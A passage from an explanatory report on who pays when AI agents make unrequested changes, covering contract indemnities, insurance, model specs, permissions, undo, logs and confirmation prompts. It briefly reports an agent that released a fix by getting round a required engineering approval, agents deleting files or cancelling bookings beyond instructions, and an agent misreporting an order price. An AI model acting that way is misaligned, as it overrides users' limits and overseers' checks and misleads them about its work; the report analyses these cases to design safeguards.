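If a user sues OpenAI over something a builder's agent did, the builder may have to indemnify OpenAI by paying its legal costs and any damages, and the liability cap doesn't apply to these payments. OpenAI doesn't promise to do the same for a builder whose users sue over the model's behaviour.

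A large builder may be able to negotiate different terms. Under OpenAI's agreement, a signed order form overrides the standard terms, so a customer spending millions can ask for a higher liability cap or a wider indemnity. A five-person company will probably accept the standard terms.

### A $50,000 refund after a model update

Suppose a small builder sells a desktop agent to 5,000 people for $10 a month and pays a developer $3,000 a month for the model. The developer updates the model, and the share of tasks with an unrequested edit rises from 1% to 4%. The builder refunds a month's subscription to 3,500 users, which costs $35,000, and pays 50 others $300 each to recover lost files, for a total of $50,000.

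The developer's indemnity won't help, because it covers only intellectual property claims. OpenAI's indemnity also applies only if a third party brings legal proceedings, and these users only complained.

The builder's remaining claim is for breach of contract. Under terms like Anthropic's, the builder would have no promise about quality to rely on. Under terms like OpenAI's, it would need to find a statement in the documentation that stopped being true, such as one that the model asks before deleting files. The definition of documentation is broad enough that the builder could argue it includes the system card. But if the card says that the model sometimes exceeds its instructions, including it helps the developer, because the model is behaving as described.

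Updating the model isn't a breach, because OpenAI may change its services. It has to notify customers only if a change materially reduces what the service can do, and the builder then has five business days to decide whether to give notice and leave. A model that makes more edits has arguably lost no functionality, so OpenAI might not have to notify anybody.

The builder would then have to prove that the update caused the extra edits. It would need dated logs showing which model handled each task, and evidence that its own prompts, tools and permissions didn't change that week. It should also run the same tasks on both versions, but the old one may no longer be available. Telling a 4% rate from a 1% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 420 runs on each version. If the developer offered a dated version of the model that stays the same, it may ask why the builder didn't use that version.

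Even good evidence would support only about $37,500 of the $50,000 claim, because there would have been a quarter as many bad edits at the old rate. The developer would also argue that the builder chose to pay refunds it didn't legally owe, so the builder should be ready to show that users had valid claims or that paying them avoided a larger loss.

The builder and developer could also dispute how the exclusion of indirect losses and lost profits applies. The builder can argue that refunds are the natural result of selling a faulty model to a company that resells it. The developer can argue that refunded subscriptions are lost revenue, which Anthropic's terms expressly exclude. The builder can more easily defend the money for file recovery as a direct loss, although Anthropic's terms also list data among the exclusions.

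| What the builder proves | Most it can recover |
|---|---|
| A broken promise, with every refund a direct loss | $36,000 (the cap) |
| The same, plus gross negligence under OpenAI's terms | $37,500 |
| A broken promise, but subscription refunds count as lost revenue | $11,250 |
| No broken promise | $0 |

Gross negligence means an extreme departure from ordinary care. Evidence that the developer had measured the increase and released the update without telling anyone might be enough to prove it, but missing the problem in testing probably wouldn't be. The builder could try an ordinary negligence claim instead, but the economic loss rule would be an obstacle, and Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence.

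The most likely result is therefore no compensation, or a small credit that the developer offers to keep the customer. Under OpenAI's terms, the party that starts an arbitration pays the filing fees, and expert evidence on 840 test runs could easily cost more than $11,250.

### Whether small builders carry too much

The builder in this example has a fair complaint, because it didn't train the model or choose the date of the update, and it can't see why the model became more likely to make edits. The developer could have caught the change once, before release, for thousands of builders, but it has less reason to check for such changes if it never pays for the builders' losses.

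Developers can reply that the builder decided what the model could touch. The builder could have sent deleted files to the Trash, or tested the new version on a few hundred tasks before giving it to customers. The builder also sets the price, and $50,000 spread over a year comes to about 83 cents a month for each subscriber, which a $10 product could probably absorb. And a developer earning $36,000 a year from a builder can't sensibly guarantee every use that builder finds for its model.

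That last point is a good argument for a cap, but it doesn't justify changing a model's behaviour without telling anyone. A fairer contract would require the developer to publish its measurements of overreach for each version and keep the old version available long enough for builders to test the new one. The developer would pay, up to a cap, for losses caused by a change it knew about and didn't disclose. Builders would bear the losses caused by the permissions they chose.

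Competition may not produce such terms if every major developer offers much the same contract. Loyal Agents points out that builders can still promise their users more than the developer promises builders. A builder that does so takes on a risk it can't pass back to the developer, and will need savings or insurance to cover it.

### What insurers cover

A builder's general liability policy is unlikely to cover losses from most unrequested changes, even if the insurer hasn't added one of the new generative AI exclusions. The standard form from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for US insurers, already excludes damages for lost electronic data and doesn't treat data as tangible property. Unwanted purchases don't count as property damage either.

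Technology errors and omissions insurance fits better, because it pays when a faulty product or service costs customers money. But these policies commonly exclude the return of fees, so the builder would have to cover the $35,000 in subscription refunds itself. They also tend to require the insurer's consent before the builder pays anyone, so a company that sent refunds before calling its insurer might get nothing for the file recovery either. Some insurers want to avoid the risk altogether. W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for errors and omissions policies that covers claims arising from any use, deployment or development of AI. A company whose only product is an AI agent would have little reason to buy a policy with that exclusion.

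Specialist cover exists. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a liability policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla's policy pays out when an AI performs worse than expected, not for every mistake. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. This kind of cover suits the $50,000 case unusually well, provided the builder measured its 1% rate before the update.

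## Preventing and undoing unrequested changes

Insurance might repay some of the small builder's $50,000, but it wouldn't stop the next model update from causing the same problem. The developer, the builder and the user can each help prevent the extra edits or make them easy to reverse.

### Who can prevent a change most cheaply

Economists who study law often assign a duty like this to the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The idea goes back to Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If that party must also pay for the harm, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

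Permanent deletion is an easy case. Suppose an agent has 2 million users, and its builder could spend $20,000, or one cent per user, on code that sends every deleted file to the Trash. If users instead spent a minute copying their files before each task, and their time is worth $20 an hour, each task would cost them 33 cents, and many would forget to make the copies. The builder should therefore write the code, even if the model issues the bad commands.

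For other changes, the least-cost avoider is someone else. Only the user knows that a folder called "old stuff" holds the wedding pictures, and they can move it somewhere safe in a few seconds. In the PocketOS case, Railway could have limited the access token to web domains. If a model treats questions as instructions, its developer can fix that once for thousands of products.

IMDA's group of lawyers disagreed about how much to expect of developers. Some would limit developers' duties to general safeguards and testing. Others thought developers had the most control over the base model and should do more. Each view seems right for some changes, which is a good reason to assign duties by type of change rather than by position in the chain.

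Burgess does assign responsibility by position, and he places it much closer to the user. In his theory the receiver is in charge, just as the person catching a ball decides whether to catch it. But a user who can refuse a change may not be able to do so easily. Lena could have stopped her agent's deletion by watching every command, which would have taken longer than tidying the desktop herself.

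Relying on a single least-cost avoider works badly when two precautions depend on each other. The Trash helps only if the user notices a missing folder before the Trash empties, so the builder and the user must both take precautions. In theory, the parties could agree to move a duty to whoever can perform it most cheaply, but consumers can't negotiate with AI companies.

The principle also doesn't settle who is responsible when everyone took sensible precautions and the agent still did something nobody expected. For these losses, IMDA's group suggested looking at how open each party had been about the risks, whether the people who benefit from the agent also bear its risks, and how reasonable it was to rely on the agent. The last factor counts against a builder that advertises its agent for unattended work.

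### What developers ask of their models

Developers control an agent's behaviour mainly through training, and the two largest US developers publish the behaviour they are aiming for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) gives the example of an agent that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the agent and the user need a shared understanding of what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. An agent asked to book a trip to London, for example, should first propose dates, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline.

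Once the user agrees to limits, the agent has to stay within them, even if going beyond them looks helpful. Under that rule, Maya's agent should not have cancelled her gym class.

Purchases, emails and deletions all count as side effects, and OpenAI wants the model to choose actions that it can easily reverse itself. Before a step that it can't reverse, it might make a backup or do a dry run, rehearsing the step without changing anything. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old promotional emails, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead. This is quite cautious, since the user had expressly authorised deletion, and it might irritate somebody trying to free up storage.

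OpenAI has since revised the document, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes reorganising the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the previous version and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

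Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants. If Maya has often let the agent swap her gym classes, it could use that history to make another swap without asking. But it could also treat a single "yes" from last spring as standing permission she never meant to give.

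Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It accepts that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, and suggests that Claude look for ways to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that are easy to reverse. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

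Training reaches more products than any other control, because one improvement to a model helps every product that uses it. But the developer has to choose one level of caution for very different products, and a model cautious enough for a family's photographs may ask too many questions in a programmer's test folder. Training also can't guarantee that a model will behave as intended. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that its released models did not yet fully follow it.

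The published rules are still useful after something goes wrong. If a developer's own guidance recommends that an agent archive emails instead of deleting them, the developer can hardly argue that nobody should expect the agent to do so.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

The builder can make some changes impossible by removing the tools an agent would need to make them, which is a stronger safeguard than telling the model not to use them. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026, updated in June) advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, a principle known as least privilege. It also advises them to enforce limits in ordinary software where they can.

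A group of lawyers heard about an agent that had fixed a bug but needed approval from the head of engineering to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way to release the fix without his approval. An approval step works only if the agent has no other way to get the same result.

Narrow access is somewhat less convenient for the user, who has to grant more whenever a task grows. It also can't prevent a mistake that uses the same permission as the task. For example, an agent that tidies a folder has to be able to move files, and it can't learn from any permission setting which ones matter most to the user.

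A preview can help prevent unrequested changes. For example, the agent lists the 212 files it plans to delete, and the user spots the one folder that shouldn't be there. This takes longer than clicking "allow", and people will skim a list of 2,000 files. The builder also has to make sure the agent then deletes only the files the user approved, because the preview doesn't protect the user if the agent makes a new plan after approval.

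IMDA recommends asking for approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, messages and permanent deletions, and when an agent does something unusual for its task. Users should also be able to add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase. Each approval request should be short and make the risk clear. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

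CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reads files without asking but needs permission to edit them. That permission lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can last for the whole project. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, including any side effects. It can also ask again if a command resembles one the user approved earlier but looks riskier. The project-long permission is probably the weak point, because a user may give it for a harmless job and forget about it.

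Singapore's framework is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents, not households that buy them. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents that focuses on security, identity and how agents connect to other systems. NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary and came out two years before Operator. Consumers can't enforce either country's guidance, but a lawyer could use it as evidence of what a careful builder does.

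### Backups and undo

Undo can stop an unrequested change from becoming a loss, and it works best for files. If Lena's 15,000 photographs average four megabytes each, a copy takes up 60 gigabytes, and storing it for a month at two cents per gigabyte would cost $1.20. Keeping the files in the Trash on her own computer costs nothing extra unless she needs the space.

The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because the same command could delete both. Undoing a change also depends on the user noticing it in time, and restoring an old version can overwrite work the user has done since.

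Some actions can't be undone. Maya can't take back her place in the class once the gym has given it to somebody else, and nobody can take back an email the recipient has read. A builder can sometimes get around this by adding a delay. If the agent holds an email for ten minutes and notifies the user, the user can cancel it. The delay is a nuisance when the message is urgent, and it doesn't help a user who is asleep.

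### What three prompts per task cost

Suppose a builder adds three confirmation prompts to every task, and this cuts the share of tasks with an unrequested change from 10% to 2%. Each prompt takes six seconds, and the user's time is worth $20 an hour. Over 1,000 tasks, the prompts take five hours, worth $100, and prevent 80 unrequested changes. The prompts are therefore worth having only if the average prevented change would have cost the user more than $1.25.

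Many unrequested changes cost less than that. A renamed file might waste ten seconds. If the average loss is $1, users are better off with no prompts.

Undo takes up users' time only after something has gone wrong. Suppose users notice 60 of the 100 unwanted changes and spend 45 seconds reversing each one. If that time is worth 25 cents per change, the reversals cost $15. If each of the other 40 changes costs them $1, the total is $55, compared with $120 for the prompts, which still let 20 changes through.

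Now suppose 99 of the changes cost 50 cents each, but the other permanently deletes a folder that costs $400 to recover. The average loss rises to about $4.50, so the prompts save much more than they cost. Undo does badly on its own because it can't reverse the deletion, but it does much better alongside a prompt that appears only before permanent changes. Assume 200 of these prompts appear over the 1,000 tasks, costing $6.67, and any prompt has an 80% chance of stopping the deletion.

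| Controls | Cost if every change loses $1 and none is permanent | Cost if 99 lose 50 cents and one loses $400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $450 |
| Three prompts per task | $120 | $190 |
| Undo | $55 | $435 |
| Undo, plus a prompt before permanent changes | $62 | $121 |

The large loss can change the answer even if it is very rare. If the other changes cost 50 cents each, a $400 loss in about one of every 530 changes raises the average above $1.25. That is about one in 5,300 tasks, so a builder that tested its agent on 1,000 tasks would probably never see it.

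The 80% figure is the weakest assumption. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands. If users stopped the $400 deletion as rarely, three prompts per task would cost about $455, slightly more than having no controls. Making the deletion reversible is far more reliable, because anyone who notices the missing folder can restore it in 45 seconds and avoid the $400 loss.

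Users bear nearly all of the burden, both the time spent on confirmation prompts and the losses from unrequested changes. A builder that considers only its own interests may therefore add too many prompts to protect itself from complaints, or remove too many to make the product feel faster.

### A log that can settle a dispute

Maya wants the builder to refund her $15. Suppose the agent's log records that she asked it to move the dentist appointment at 6:02 and that it found the clash a minute later. The log also records that the gym's website displayed the $15 fee and that the agent accepted it without showing her a prompt. These entries show what she asked for, what information the agent had, and whether she had a chance to object. They leave the two sides little to dispute except whether a reasonable user would have expected the cancellation.

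Besides listing the agent's actions, the log should show the state of each file, booking or setting before and after the agent changed it. It should also include the exact words of every prompt shown to the user and how long the user took to answer, since a click after half a second is weak evidence that the user considered the decision. It should record blocked actions too, because they help distinguish an agent that made a single mistake from one that tried three ways around a restriction before succeeding. If the agent passed work to another agent, the log must show which of them acted and for whom.

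IMDA suggests recording the agent's plan and reasoning as well. Since a model's stated reasons can be wrong, they should appear separately from the record of what the agent did.

For purchases, the log also needs evidence from outside the agent. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) warn users of its agents that "approval alone doesn’t confirm an order" and tell them to check the merchant's confirmation. Operator reported $19.68 for an order that cost $31.43, an error that would have been obvious immediately if the log had included the shop's receipt.

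It makes sense for the builder to keep the full log, since its software produces it, and to send the user a readable copy after each task. Neither should hold the only copy, because the user may want to sue the builder, and users can lose or edit their files.

The builder could include a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the full log. If anyone altered the log later, the code would no longer match it. Some businesses already go further. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, records every step of its payroll agent's work, including blocked actions, in a ledger that others can check for tampering.

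The main drawback of a complete log is the risk to privacy. A log of an afternoon spent sorting email contains other people's messages, which would be valuable to thieves. Recording file names and digital fingerprints instead of contents reduces the risk, though someone may then need a backup to show what the agent deleted. The builder also has to decide how long to keep the log. People with a claim under the EU directive have three years to sue, so a log deleted after 30 days won't help many of them.

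### What the user can sensibly do

Users can protect themselves best before the agent starts and after it finishes. Lena could give it a copy of her desktop folder and keep the original. Someone who wants an agent to shop could give it a prepaid card with $50 on it, which limits the loss even if every other safeguard fails. Afterwards, users can check the Trash, sent messages and order confirmations for changes they didn't request. These steps take a few minutes and don't require watching the agent work.

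Undo works less well for changes that users wouldn't think to look for. Someone who asked an agent to speed up a laptop has no reason to check whether the photo backup is still on. The builder therefore has to list such changes prominently. IMDA also wants users to know in advance what an agent can do, what data it can reach and whom to contact when it malfunctions.

Some advice meant for organisations is unrealistic at home. IMDA warns against installing OpenClaw on a main work or personal device that holds sensitive data. A family with one laptop probably can't set aside a spare machine for it, as a company can.

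Wang and colleagues observe that people deploying agents often have to choose between letting the agent run to the end and approving every step. They conclude that users need controls between these two options, and that an approval checkpoint alone would miss some of the failures they collected. For example, asking the user for approval does not protect a stranger who loses a place on a waitlist.

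### Whether more asking makes agents useless

People use agents to avoid doing a job themselves, and an agent that keeps asking questions leaves them with part of it. Most Claude Code users have switched off at least some of its prompts, which suggests that they find the questions a burden. OpenAI also acknowledged in the October 2025 version that confirming every step is often impractical, and that asking about trivial actions could teach people to approve everything.

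But asking can also help an agent do the job. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues gave coding agents vague requests and found that they performed significantly better when they could ask the user for the missing details. But the agents were bad at telling which requests were vague. Such an agent will ask unnecessary questions about clear tasks and guess at unclear ones, which is roughly what users complain about.

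Builders can also make many permission prompts unnecessary by running an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area where its commands can't affect the rest of the computer. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Singapore's government technology agency lets its developers use sandboxes in which agents can run some commands without approval.

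Dayos, a business software company featured in IMDA's framework, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of the requests, such as password resets, the employee who made the request confirms the agent's proposal, and no engineer is involved. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Even with these limits, it replaced the company's old ticketing system in 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year.

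The same sorting would work at home, though a family may tolerate fewer questions than programmers and IT departments do, or want more. An agent could rename and file documents without asking, show Maya the $15 fee before it cancels her class, and be unable to empty the Trash.
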